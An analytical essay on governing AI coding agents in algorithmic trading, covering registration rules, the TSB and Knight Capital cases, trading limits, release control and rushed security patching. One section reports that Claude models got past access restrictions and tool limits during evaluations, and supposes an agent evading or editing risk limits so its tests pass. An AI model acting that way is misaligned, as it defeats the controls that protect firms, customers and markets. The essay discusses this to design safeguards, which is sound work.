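A strategist working with several agents is similar to both the person who does everything and the employee who directs an outside company. In each case, one employee decides what the algorithm should do and is responsible for getting it built. An engineer who only maintains the agents' accounts probably doesn't have to register. If he also writes standing instructions that determine how every algorithm handles rejected orders, he is helping to design the algorithms, and it is less clear whether he has to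 register.

One passage in the SEC's order could conflict with this reading. For algorithms from outside suppliers, it requires a registered trader to *perform* any significant modification the broker makes after launch. Taken literally, this would rule out using agents for such modifications, since they can't register. But elsewhere the order allows the registered person to supervise or direct a modification instead, so it is probably enough for a registered strategist to direct the agent.

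A bigger concern is whether the strategist has the knowledge the requirement is meant to ensure. Its stated aim is to have at least one registered person who understands both the trading strategy and its technical implementation well enough to evaluate whether the algorithm is designed to comply with the rules. A strategist who can't read code may understand only the strategy. Passing the exam doesn't show that she understands the implementation, because it is the ordinary exam for securities traders. A broker in this position would better meet the aim by also registering an engineer who reads the code the agents write.

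FINRA exempted junior developers partly because it expected the competence of registered staff to influence the people working under them. An agent doesn't pick up a lead developer's habits by working under her. Her training affects the code only if she puts what she knows into the agent's instructions and tests, for example that the algorithm must mark short sales correctly and avoid trading with itself.

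### The fine on TSB's technology chief

In the UK, responsibility also falls on people who may never see a change. *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) explains that the government introduced the regime in 2016 to uphold individual accountability in financial services. Senior managers must take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with regulatory requirements. The most instructive case for software changes involved a retail bank, though it did not involve AI.

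In April 2018, TSB moved its customers to a new banking platform. The data transferred successfully, but online, telephone and mobile banking failed, and all of the bank's branches had problems. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), the disruption affected 1.9 million customers and took at least eight months to resolve. TSB paid £32.7 million in redress, and the PRA and the FCA jointly fined it £48.65 million, as the Bank of England later reported.

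The PRA also fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's chief information officer, for relying too heavily on assurances from SABIS, the sister company that built and ran the platform. It did not fine him for the technical problems themselves, which were largely due to configuration, capacity and coding. The PRA set the penalty at 15% of his annual income, or £116,600, then reduced it by 30% to £81,620 because he settled early.

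On 5 April, SABIS sent a letter saying it was confident that the platform would be ready. Some tests were still outstanding, and SABIS wrote that it felt "comfortable" that they would raise no concerns. Its most important subcontractors had also confirmed their readiness, though all except one gave caveats about unfinished tasks or tests. On 17 April, Abarca assured the board in one paragraph that SABIS was prepared and that its confirmation could be relied on. The board papers didn't include the letter. The next day, TSB decided to go ahead.

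The PRA found that the confirmations were partly statements of good intention or expectation, not of fact about completed work. SABIS finished the outstanding tests on 17 April, but Abarca did not ask for an updated confirmation. He had also failed to have SABIS formally reassessed after problems with services that went live early. The PRA concluded that his conduct fell outside the range of reasonable responses for someone in his position, and that senior managers "cannot outsource their responsibilities". It did not find that he had acted dishonestly or recklessly.

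An agent's message that a change is "ready for release" could be the same kind of assurance as the letter from SABIS. A senior manager who wants to rely on it should find out which tests have run, whether anything is unfinished, and whether somebody other than the agent has checked the work. She should pass this evidence to whoever makes the decision. If agents have caused trouble in several small releases, she should reassess them before they work on a large one.

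The comparison has limits. The PRA applied its outsourcing rules to a project that had taken more than two years, and those rules don't clearly cover an agent that a firm runs itself. A senior manager also can't examine the evidence for each of 200 changes a week. For routine changes, reasonable steps would more likely mean making sure the process produces reliable evidence and checking a sample of it.

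### What UK senior managers still don't know

How much assurance a senior manager needs before relying on AI is still unclear. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2023) reports that respondents to a consultation considered the regime and firms' existing governance sufficient for AI risks. By January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee wanted the FCA to explain before the end of the year what level of assurance it expected from senior managers, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard noted that the committee appeared to have heard that worries about personal liability were discouraging some firms from using AI.

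The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, gives examples of good and poor practice. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026) lists governance and accountability among the main subjects and notes the FCA's long-standing position that it won't introduce rules specific to AI. In Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle said the examples reveal little about what the regulator expects.

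In November the FCA set out its expectations for agentic AI products in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). It reminded firms that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). A senior manager therefore can't blame the agent, but the reminder doesn't establish how much checking is enough.

It may also be unclear which senior manager is responsible. If an agent working for the trading desk introduces a fault, the head of trading may regard it as a technology problem. Addleshaw Goddard considers it unlikely that a senior manager could escape responsibility by pointing to colleagues in charge of IT or risk. Both the head of trading and the technology chief could therefore have to show what steps they took. A firm can make this easier by writing down who decides which tasks agents may do, who sets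 their permissions and who can stop them.

The FCA confirmed a first set of reforms to the regime in April 2026, and in July a bill to remove the regime's more prescriptive requirements was before the House of Lords, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026). Katten's *Streamlining senior manager accountability* explains that the reforms are meant to reduce the regulatory burden while preserving the core principles of individual accountability, so senior managers shouldn't expect them to remove liability for what agents do.

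### Compliance staff and code that nobody wrote

RTS 6 also requires compliance staff to have "at least a general understanding" of how the firm's trading systems and algorithms work. The FCA's handbook has a similar requirement for compliance staff at trading venues. A compliance officer at the broker should probably know that the router now uses midpoint orders, when it uses them, and how this could lead to duplicate orders or unfair treatment of customers, but doesn't need to be able to read code.

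Agents could make this easier. An officer who is reluctant to interrupt a busy programmer can ask an agent to explain the router in plain language as often as she likes. But the explanation could be wrong, or could describe what the code was supposed to do rather than what it does. As a precaution, she can ask the agent to predict how the router would handle ten real orders, then compare its predictions with a replay.

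Under the same article, compliance staff must be "in continuous contact" with people in the firm who have detailed technical knowledge of the algorithms. This presupposes that such people exist. They did when employees wrote the code, but a firm that uses coding agents could have an algorithm that no employee knows in detail. Access to an agent wouldn't satisfy the rule, because it refers to persons within the firm. RTS 6 separately requires enough staff with sufficient technical knowledge of the algorithms, so the firm could be in breach even if its change records were perfect.

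A firm can avoid this by giving each algorithm a human maintainer, who has to learn the code but doesn't have to write it. She could make a small change by hand every few months to show that she still can. This takes some time, but it gives the firm someone who can help if the coding agent is unavailable during an incident.

Compliance and risk staff must also have enough authority to challenge those responsible for algorithmic trading if it causes disorderly markets or looks like market abuse. They need someone to challenge, so this authority is of little use if the answer to every question about an algorithm is that the agent chose to do it that way.

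### Whether naming people only adds blame

Critics could object that naming all these people exposes them to blame for faults they can't control. Suppose a developer supervises agents that make 40 changes a day, and one contains a fault that the tests, the approver and a second AI all missed. She could not realistically have found it, but her name is in the record. Naming her doesn't make the next fault less likely, and it may make things worse if good engineers refuse the role or managers give it to someone too junior to object. She may also start to hide problems that the firm needs her to report.

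This objection is right about some arrangements, but the person named in the record isn't automatically to blame for the fault. Article 5(7) only requires the firm to know who made and approved a change. The TSB case suggests that personal liability depends on whether someone's conduct was reasonable, since the PRA didn't hold Abarca responsible for the coding faults themselves. Regulation SCI is more explicit. Under its safe harbour, an exchange's staff aren't liable for contributing to certain violations of the regulation's systems compliance rule if they reasonably carried out their duties under the exchange's policies and had no reasonable cause to believe that the policies were materially deficient or not being enforced.

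People can also control the risk of a fault without being able to find the fault. Someone decided how many changes the agents could make in a day, which parts of the router they could edit, and how many reviewers to employ. If these decisions left the developer unable to check the work, whoever made them had more control over the outcome than she did.

Good change records can show when an approver has had too many changes to review carefully. If one approver's name appears on 4,000 material changes in a year, she approved an average of 16 per working day. This reflects badly on her, but worse on the senior manager who gave her the job and could see the numbers. Without the records, the firm could present the fault as one careless approval.

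The reply fails if the named person has no power to act. A developer who can't reject a change, limit the number of agents or ask for more time would be named mainly to take the blame. Before adding a name to the record, the firm should ask what that person could have done differently, and whether she had the time and authority to do it. If she could not have acted differently, the record can still name her as a source of information, but responsibility for the risk should go to the manager who could have changed the arrangement.

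## Release, trading limits and shutdown

After someone approves a change, a person or a program has to copy it to the production servers, and the code running there may differ from the code the approver saw. On 1 August 2012, one of the eight servers running Knight Capital's order router had the wrong code, and the broker lost more than $460 million.

### What went wrong at Knight Capital

The details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings. Knight accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. Its router took each customer's order, the parent order, and sent smaller child orders to trading venues until it had bought or sold the full amount.

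The New York Stock Exchange was due to start a programme for retail orders on 1 August, and Knight wrote router code so that its customers could take part. Knight meant this code to replace Power Peg, an old function it had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. To switch on the new function, Knight reused the flag (a yes/no marker on an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. This was safe only if every server had the new code.

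Power Peg used to count the shares traded for each parent order and stop when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and didn't retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending child orders indefinitely if anything started it.

From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody noticed. Knight had no written procedure that required a second technician to check the release.

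At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began emailing a group of employees messages that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them as they arrived.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg. The router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached the router.

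Knight's technology staff looked for the cause while the router stayed connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and orders with the flag then started Power Peg on those servers too. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold short another $3.15 billion. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading.

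Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule.

### Whether an agent would make the same mistakes

The middle column of this table is inference. The "general duty" in the last column is the Market Access Rule's requirement to have controls reasonably designed to manage the risks of market access. The SEC applied that requirement to Knight's release process as well as to its orders.

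| Knight's error | More or less likely with an agent? | Current rule |
|---|---|---|
| Left unused code on live servers | Less, because an agent can find and remove it cheaply | General duty |
| Moved the share counter without retesting | Less, if the agent reruns all tests after each edit and they cover the old code | RTS 6, Article 5; general duty |
| Reused an old flag | About the same | RTS 6, Article 5; general duty |
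| Missed one server | Less with a fixed release script, about the same if the agent copies files step by step | General duty |
| Had nobody check the release | More, if staff accept the agent's own report that it succeeded | RTS 6, Article 11 (in part); general duty |
| Didn't act on 97 emails | Less, because an agent can read every message | RTS 6, Article 16 (arguably); general duty |
| Had no automatic limit that stopped the router | No difference | RTS 6, Article 15; specific duties in the Market Access Rule |
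| Removed the working code | Unclear, since an agent may diagnose faster but also act faster on a wrong diagnosis | RTS 6, Articles 12 and 14; general duty |

An agent could search the router's code and find that the flag had previously started Power Peg. But it couldn't learn from the code that one server would miss the update, so it might reuse the flag for the same reason Knight did.

Article 11 only partly covers the missing check because it requires a review before the change. An EU firm could review the new code thoroughly and still miss the eighth server, since that mistake happened during the release. The SEC concluded that a written procedure for a simple double-check could have prevented the events of 1 August. Today a short script, with no AI, can do this check more reliably than a second technician. It can compare hashes and keep the router offline if any server differs from the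 approved version.

### Limits that work whoever wrote the code

The EU, the UK and the US all require automatic limits on orders, and these apply equally to code written by a person or an agent.

Article 8 of RTS 6 requires firms to set limits before deployment. The broker with the midpoint order might start with one stock, one exchange, 500 orders a day and a position of at most 10,000 shares.

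Article 15 of the European Commission's regulation requires pre-trade controls, including price collars, which block orders priced too far from the market, and caps on the value and size of an order and the number of messages the firm sends. Knight's child orders would have passed most checks of this kind, because each was ordinary on its own. The average trade was only about 100 shares. Knight had a price collar set at 9.5% from the best available price, but it didn't cover orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction, which included all 212 of the customer orders.

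Of the controls in Article 15, the repeated execution throttle best fits Knight's fault. After an algorithm has run a set number of times, the system must switch off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. If Knight had limited its router to 100 child orders per customer order, the 212 customer orders could have produced at most 21,200 child orders instead of millions.

Article 16 requires real-time monitoring by the trader in charge and by an independent risk function, and alerts within five seconds of the event. ESMA does not consider the head of a trading desk independent of its traders, and doubts that an IT function has the power to challenge them. By the same reasoning, a monitoring agent run by the IT department would probably not count as the independent function.

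Even five seconds can be expensive when a router is sending orders. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so five seconds cost around $850,000. Taking two more minutes to understand the alert and act on it would cost another $20 million. Knight's senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened, but their monitoring tool didn't display the limits or send alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

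Article 12 requires a kill switch that cancels unexecuted orders. It can't undo trades, and the definition doesn't require it to block new orders. Cancelling orders would have done little for Knight while the faulty server kept sending more. A firm therefore also needs a way to shut down the algorithm. Article 14 requires this, along with a plan for the remaining positions. The shutdown must not cause disorderly trading, and the firm has to test these arrangements every year.

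### What the Market Access Rule adds

The US rule requires brokers to block orders that would exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds for each customer and for the broker as a whole. They must also block orders that are wrong in price or size, or that look like duplicates. According to the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), these controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions. The broker must also restrict its market access systems to authorised persons and make sure surveillance staff receive immediate reports of trades.

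The SEC found that Knight checked orders before they reached its router but had no adequate check on what came out of it. A limit only protects against faults in the code that comes before it. If an agent adds a small program between the limit and the exchange, for example to convert messages into a new format, the limit won't catch that program's mistakes.

Secondly, a limit must be linked to a control that enforces it. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had never linked this limit to any automatic control, so the router kept sending orders. An agent reading the firm's documents would find the limit and might assume that it was enforced automatically.

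Each year the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule. Knight's chief executive mistakenly certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply. If agents make hundreds of changes a month, even a correctly worded certificate may soon be out of date unless the firm checks after each release that the controls still work.

### How much a limit can save

If a firm caps its exposure at *E*, and prices move against it by a fraction *m* before it can sell its unwanted shares, its loss is at most

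*E* × *m*

With a cap of $50 million and an adverse move of 5%, the bound is $2.5 million. The firm controls the cap, but the 5% is a guess about the market. Knight's loss was about 7% of the $6.65 billion it had bought and sold short. The table shows how the bound changes with the cap and the adverse move.

| Exposure | 5% move | 7% move | 15% move |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million (the limit Knight never connected) | $100,000 | $140,000 | $300,000 |
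| $50 million | $2.5 million | $3.5 million | $7.5 million |
| $6.65 billion (what Knight held) | $333 million | $466 million | $998 million |

These figures depend on how the firm measures exposure. The cap has to apply to the sum of long and short positions. Subtracting Knight's short positions from its long ones gives only $350 million, but they were in different stocks, so both could lose money at once. The cap also has to include orders that haven't traded yet, which Knight's position limits left out. Ten algorithms with separate caps of $50 million could still build up $500 million of exposure, so the firm needs a cap on its total exposure as well.

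An exposure cap also doesn't limit losses from repeated buying and selling. Suppose a faulty algorithm buys $50 million of shares every minute and immediately sells them at a price 0.1% lower. It never exceeds the cap, but it loses $50,000 a minute, or $19.5 million over a full US trading day. The firm needs a limit on total losses to stop this. Knight had such a limit, with an automatic shutdown, for certain strategies of one trading group, but it had nothing similar for the router.

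### Faults that stay within the limits

Trading limits are good at catching a program that trades far too much, but they often miss one that trades normal amounts in the wrong way.

With a price collar of 9.5% and a best offer of $50, a router can pay up to $54.75 a share without triggering it. A coding agent's rounding mistake might cost customers one cent a share, which is well within the collar. On 5 million shares a day, that is $50,000 a day, or $1 million in 20 trading days. Customers bear most of that loss, so the firm's own loss limit wouldn't catch it.

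A collar also needs accurate prices. If it uses the same outdated prices as the algorithm, every order will look reasonable. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 when one of its desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and generated live quotes from it on Monday morning. Knight fixed that system, but the SEC criticised the firm for not asking whether its controls could stop erroneous orders, whichever system sent them.

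Trading limits can also fail when trades are mis-booked. If an agent's change causes a purchase to be recorded as a sale, the trade itself is fine, but the firm miscalculates its exposure and every limit based on it is wrong. Article 17 of RTS 6 addresses this by requiring firms to reconcile their records with those of venues, brokers and clearing firms, in real time where these provide the information. Some booking errors also break the law without necessarily losing money. During the 45 minutes, Knight marked short sales as ordinary sales, an error that no limit on price or size would detect.

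A router might also send too few orders. If an agent's change makes the router silently drop orders during a trading halt, customers' shares go unsold while the price falls, and a cap on activity won't catch the problem. The firm needs an alert for customer orders that have waited too long.

Limits help least inside an exchange's matching engine. Suppose a change makes the engine fill newer orders before older ones at the same price. Every order is valid and every broker stays within its limits, but the wrong firms get the trades. Once the exchange notices the fault, it can halt trading, but that stops everyone. Tests and proofs before release therefore matter more for an exchange than for a broker. By the time of the Knight order, the SEC had also brought a case against an exchange, Nasdaq, over violations that resulted from weak procedures and limitations in a system's design.

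### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, a firm first gives new code a small share of its orders and increases the share if nothing goes wrong. Knight released its code in stages, adding servers one by one, but it did this before the exchange's programme had started, so the firm couldn't see in the early stages how the code would handle the new orders. All the servers began receiving those orders on the same day, 1 August.

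Staging the release by orders would have been safer, for example by accepting the new order type for one stock only. How much a firm learns from each stage depends on the number of orders it covers. If the router handles a million orders a day and the first stage covers 1% of them, a fault that affects one order in 10,000 has a 63% chance of appearing on the first day and about a 95% chance of appearing within three days.

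Agents make this harder because they produce changes faster than a firm can observe them. If agents release 40 changes a day and each needs three days of observation, the firm is observing 120 changes at any time, and a fault could come from any one of them or from a combination. The firm can group each day's changes into one release, which leaves fewer versions to compare but more changes to search through in each one when something breaks.

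Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, is safe only if that version can handle current orders, data and exchange rules. Knight's attempt made things worse because it restored the old code while orders with the new flag were still arriving. A firm can check for this problem before the release by running the old version on the new messages in a test environment. The designated person could review the rollback plan together with the change, so that staff don't have to improvise one in an emergency.

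Whoever is in charge should also stop the orders before looking for the cause. This matters even more with an agent, which could try ten fixes in ten minutes, and in a live market each failed fix could make the problem worse, as Knight's did. The SEC found that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, and a firm can give an agent the same guidance in writing. Removing the agent's access to the live router until the orders have stopped is safer still.

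### Whether an agent may release code

RTS 6 requires a person to authorise a substantial update but doesn't specify who or what must then copy the files, so an agent could carry out a release that a person has approved. This is less certain in the US, where access is limited to "authorized persons". A broker could again argue that the agent is a tool of the employee who instructed it, though that argument is weaker for agents that run on a schedule.

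Firms have little reason to give an agent general release rights, even if the law allows it. A fixed script can check that an approval exists, copy the approved version to every server and compare the hashes. The agent can prepare everything the script needs, but it shouldn't be able to edit the script or log in to the servers. This barely slows the firm down, because copying files takes little time compared with writing and reviewing the code.

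The case for letting an agent stop a release is better. An agent that read Knight's emails at 8:01 could have kept the router offline until someone had looked at them. But a false alarm would also keep customers from trading while the router was down, so the firm might let the agent pause a single algorithm but leave a complete shutdown to a person. A person should also decide whether to restart. Article 15 already requires this for a system that a throttle has switched off, because a "designated staff member" must re-enable it and an agent is not one.

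### Whether an agent may change its own limits

ESMA uses the term "hard block" for a limit that traders can't get around, so a limit that the trading desk can lift by itself doesn't count as one. ESMA thinks traders shouldn't be able to override a hard block, even with a third party's consent, without a thorough review first. Risk management and compliance should take part in any change to the limit.

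ESMA was writing about traders, so applying this rule to coding agents is an analogy. It seems a good one, because the rule is meant to keep anyone trying to complete a task, whether a trade or a coding job, from controlling the limit that could block it. The analogy is imperfect because a trader may have a bonus at stake and an agent doesn't, but an agent usually has more power over the limit because it can edit the code.

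Where possible, ESMA wants firms to hard-code trading limits in the algorithm, so that nobody can enter an order above them. This stops traders from exceeding the limits because they usually can't change the code. But a coding agent that maintains the algorithm can also edit any limits inside it. The firm should therefore keep at least one set of limits in a separate program between the algorithm and the exchange, which the agent can't change.

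The agent could also get around a limit without editing it. ESMA warns against traders splitting a blocked order into pieces small enough to pass. An agent could write code that does this automatically, perhaps because a test fails whenever the limit rejects an order. The separate program therefore has to check the combined size of the pieces as well as each one.

There is some evidence that agents work around restrictions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's Claude models got past access restrictions on outside systems or limits on one of their own tools. Anthropic found that the cases had minimal real-world impact and considered them much less severe than security incidents it had reported earlier in the year. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026)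 reports that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

These cases are a good reason not to rely on an instruction such as "do not change the risk limits", although none involved a trading system and they don't show how often an agent would change a limit to finish a task. Anthropic responded by removing access, and a trading firm can block an agent's access to its limits before anything goes wrong.

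An agent can still analyse how often each limit blocks valid orders and propose a better value, which risk management and compliance can accept or reject. The proposal would go through change control like any other material change.

### Whether strong limits make the author unimportant

One could argue that all this makes it unimportant who writes the code. People wrote and released Knight's code, and a working limit of $2 million would have stopped it almost immediately. The same limit would stop an agent's mistake just as quickly. On this view, firms should focus on limits, which work in milliseconds, and worry less about code review, which people often do badly.

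For preventing sudden, very large losses, trading limits generally matter more than who wrote the code. A firm that has to choose between a second reviewer and a tested, firm-wide exposure cap should build the cap first. But who wrote the code may still matter for faults that limits miss, such as wrong prices and mis-booked trades. For those, the firm still depends on tests and on someone who understands what the code should do.

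Limits also cap the loss from each incident, but not how many incidents occur. If each incident can cost up to $2.5 million, a firm that has one a year could lose up to $2.5 million annually, and a firm that has one a month could lose up to $30 million. Agents could reduce the number of incidents by making fewer mistakes per change, or increase it by making many more changes.

Trading limits are also enforced by software, so an agent that writes both the order router and the program that checks it may make the same mistake in both, as it can when it tests its own code. Someone other than that agent should write the specification for the limits and test them with orders they should block. ESMA expects firms to test these controls before deployment, after any major change to them, and after any event that suggests they aren't working.

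A firm can also measure whether its agent-written code triggers pre-trade controls more often than code people wrote. ESMA expects firms to count how often these controls trigger, so a firm that records which versions agents wrote can compare blocked orders per million for the two groups. The comparison is only fair between similar kinds of change, since a new trading strategy will trigger more blocks than a library update. If agent-written versions still trigger twice as many, something earlier in the firm's process needs attention, even if the limits are preventing large losses.

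## Urgent security fixes

A broker can usually delay a new order type for a few days while people test and review it, but a security flaw may need to be fixed sooner. Suppose the library that the router uses to read exchange messages has a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on the server by sending a specially made message. An attacker may be able to exploit it within two days, while the full testing and review process takes five.

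Change control normally includes an emergency route for urgent fixes. One or two people approve the fix within hours, testers run only the most important tests, and the firm completes the review and documentation once the fix is live. This works while emergencies are rare, because the same staff must later finish the checks they skipped.

### What the rules allow in an emergency

In the EU, Article 17 of the European Commission's technical standard under DORA requires firms to have procedures and tools for emergency changes "that provide adequate safeguards", but it doesn't define an emergency. After the change, the firm must "document, re-evaluate, assess, and approve" it, according to the full text in Springlex's *Article 17 ICT change management* (2024). Formal approval can therefore come after release.

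The rest of Article 17 still applies, including the separation between approving a change and requesting or implementing it. A developer who has an agent write an urgent fix on Saturday therefore can't also approve it on Monday. The firm also needs a procedure for aborting or reversing the change.

Article 10 requires emergency procedures for patches, which are updates that repair software flaws. It also requires firms to test patches, with no exception for urgent ones. Firms set their own deadlines for installing patches and must escalate if they can't meet them, so a firm may wait. Deciding whether to wait is hardest for critical systems such as the order router, which need the most testing but where a break-in could also do the most harm.

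RTS 6 is stricter than DORA about timing. In both the EU and the UK, it requires firms to review material changes before making them, even in an emergency. If an urgent fix may alter how the router behaves, approval afterwards is not enough, so the firm needs a designated reviewer it can reach at night.

Regulation SCI's duty to test changes before implementing them has no emergency exception either, but it doesn't specify how much testing is enough. An exchange could probably comply by running an hour of well-chosen tests before releasing a patch, if its written policies provide for this, but not by releasing the patch and testing it the next day.

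| Rule | Before an urgent fix goes live | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| DORA standard | Safeguards, some testing and a way to reverse the fix | Document, reassess and approve it |
| RTS 6 (EU and UK) | Review by a designated person, if the change is material | Keep the record of the change |
| Regulation SCI | Testing | Include it in the quarterly report, if material |

### Why emergencies are becoming common

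AI has made software flaws much easier to find. In November 2026, Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in its software, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to figures from the security firm Qualys in The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Forlini's *'A failure of implementation'* (2026) reported that Bank of America had 3,000 of its own staff patching flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model and hired 1,000 contractors to help them.

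Attackers have the same AI tools. UK authorities warn that advanced AI can let them exploit a flaw within hours or days, when they used to need weeks or months. A five-day process that used to be fast enough may now be too slow.

Coding agents speed up the writing of fixes, but the firm still has to test and approve them. If a developer needed two days to write a fix and the firm needs five to test and approve it, an agent cuts the total from seven days to about five. Any further saving has to come from testing and approval, so the emergency route becomes more tempting as agents get faster.

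A fast fix can also change how a system trades. To repair the message library, an agent might make it reject any message above a certain length. The fix takes three minutes, blocks the attack and passes the security test. But when the exchange cancels many orders at once, it confirms this in one long message, which the router now discards. The router's records still show those orders as open, so it never sends them to another venue, and customers' shares go unsold.

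Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that the discovery and patching of flaws should peak and then slow down as organisations repair the underlying problems in their software. *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*, from Britain's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, similarly describes the patches as addressing decades of technical debt, meaning old weaknesses left unfixed. A slowdown is plausible for old code, which has a finite number of flaws. But firms that use agents are also producing new code faster than before, and if it contains as many flaws per line as the old code, the emergencies will continue.

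### What supervisors have told firms about speed

In May 2026, the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the eurozone's largest banks, told them to speed up technology fixes, according to *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026). US regulators had set no formal expectations at that point. The ECB can't amend DORA, so eurozone banks have to make fixes faster while still complying with Articles 10 and 17. By December, European authorities faced calls for "quick and dirty" answers and for action on big technology companies' poor patching, according to *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026).

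The UK authorities first issued a joint statement on 15 May (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). The FCA advises firms on its website to consider automated and AI-enabled defences that work about as fast as AI-driven attacks.

On 19 November, the PRA, the FCA and the Bank of England gave more detail in a set of "effective practices" on AI and cyber risk. Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have* (2026) reports that the authorities want firms to move from periodic patching to exposure management, continuously looking for any weakness an attacker could use, starting with systems that face the outside world and working inwards. They encourage automatic patching where feasible, particularly "hot patching", which doesn't interrupt the service. They also warn that advanced AI can give different results when it repeats the same assessment, so firms need to validate its output.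 They say human oversight should be "meaningful, risk-based and capable of changing outcomes".

The practices are not binding. They appeared alongside a consultation on cyber resilience that closes on 26 February 2027, but they are not part of it or of the authorities' formal expectations. A UK trading firm therefore can't rely on them to let a program install a material patch on its order router without the prior review RTS 6 requires. Automatic patching suits email servers and office laptops better. Trading systems also need hot patching less in markets that close. The main US stock market session ends at 4 p.m. and the next begins at 9:30 a.m., which leaves 17.5 hours to install and check a patch.

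### The outages of November 2026

Failures in mid-November showed how disruptive ordinary technical changes can be, and many people blamed AI. Microsoft had a major outage on Thursday 12 November, and the next day the Federal Aviation Administration stopped all flights in the US. *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026) reports that a fault at JPMorgan Chase caused delays at several large banks on Monday 16 November, and that customers had problems with Bank of America, Wells Fargo, U.S. Bank and the payment service Zelle. Apple services and an internal network at the National Security Agency also failed that week.

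*Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a later Washington Sun report that bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that the outages came from rushed fixes for flaws that AI had found. A congressional official told the newspaper that organisations were pushing through "a lot of patches all at once", according to *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026).

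The fact-checking site Crosscheck rated the report's main claim misleading in *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026), because the claim rested on three anonymous sources and contradicted the official explanations from the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA.

Crosscheck has a strong case on the air traffic failure. Officials traced it to maintenance at a facility in Arkansas, where replacing copper wire with fibre optic cable flooded an older system with data, according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026). That work was not a security patch. The case is weaker for JPMorgan. The bank blamed a software bug, as Dina (2026) reported in *Chase blames a software bug for Monday’s US online banking outages*, but a faulty patch is also a software bug, so this explanation neither confirms nor rules out the Washington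 Sun's account.

On-the-record accounts of the bank outages differ. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Forlini that botched patches were linked to both the NSA's outage and the banking outages. *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026) reported on 24 November that Brian Moynihan, the bank's chief executive, had blamed real-time AI cybersecurity patching for recent glitches. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told Congress that the outages were separate and came from "maintenance and technical changes". But nobody appears to have published a technical account showing how a particular patch brought down a bank's systems. Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science, complained to ABC News that no one had "fully explained anything".

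Hurried patches probably caused some of the banking trouble, and AI had probably found many of the flaws they were meant to fix. There is no comparable evidence that AI wrote the faulty patches. Moynihan's phrase could describe patching *by* AI or patching *because of* AI, and the other accounts support the second reading. None of the reported failures was in an exchange or an order router.

The remedy depends on who wrote the fixes. If AI-written fixes had failed, firms would need better specifications and more independent tests for their agents' work. If people installed too many patches too quickly, firms need more capacity to test patches or a better way to choose which can wait.

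### When waiting is cheaper

A firm can compare the expected cost of waiting with that of rushing. Suppose full testing takes *d* days, the chance of a successful attack each day is *p*, and a breach would cost *B*. Rushing adds a chance *q* of an outage that costs *C*. For small daily chances, the expected costs are approximately

waiting: *d* × *p* × *B*

rushing: *q* × *C*

An illustrative case has a five-day wait, a breach cost of 100, an added outage chance of 3% and an outage cost of 20. The costs can be in any unit.

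| Daily chance of attack | Cost of waiting five days | Cost of patching now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.12% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.05% | 0.25 | 0.6 |

Patching now and waiting to test the patch cost the same if the chance of an attacker exploiting the flaw is 0.12% a day. The firm should therefore patch now if the chance is 0.5% a day, but wait and test if it is 0.05%.

The result also depends on how the system might fail. An outage cost of 20 could be reasonable for a router that stops working, but one that keeps running and sends wrong orders may do far more damage, as happened at Knight Capital. If that failure would cost 100, rushing costs 3, and waiting is better even at a 0.5% daily chance of attack. Trading limits that work independently of the router reduce that cost, so a firm with good limits can patch faster.

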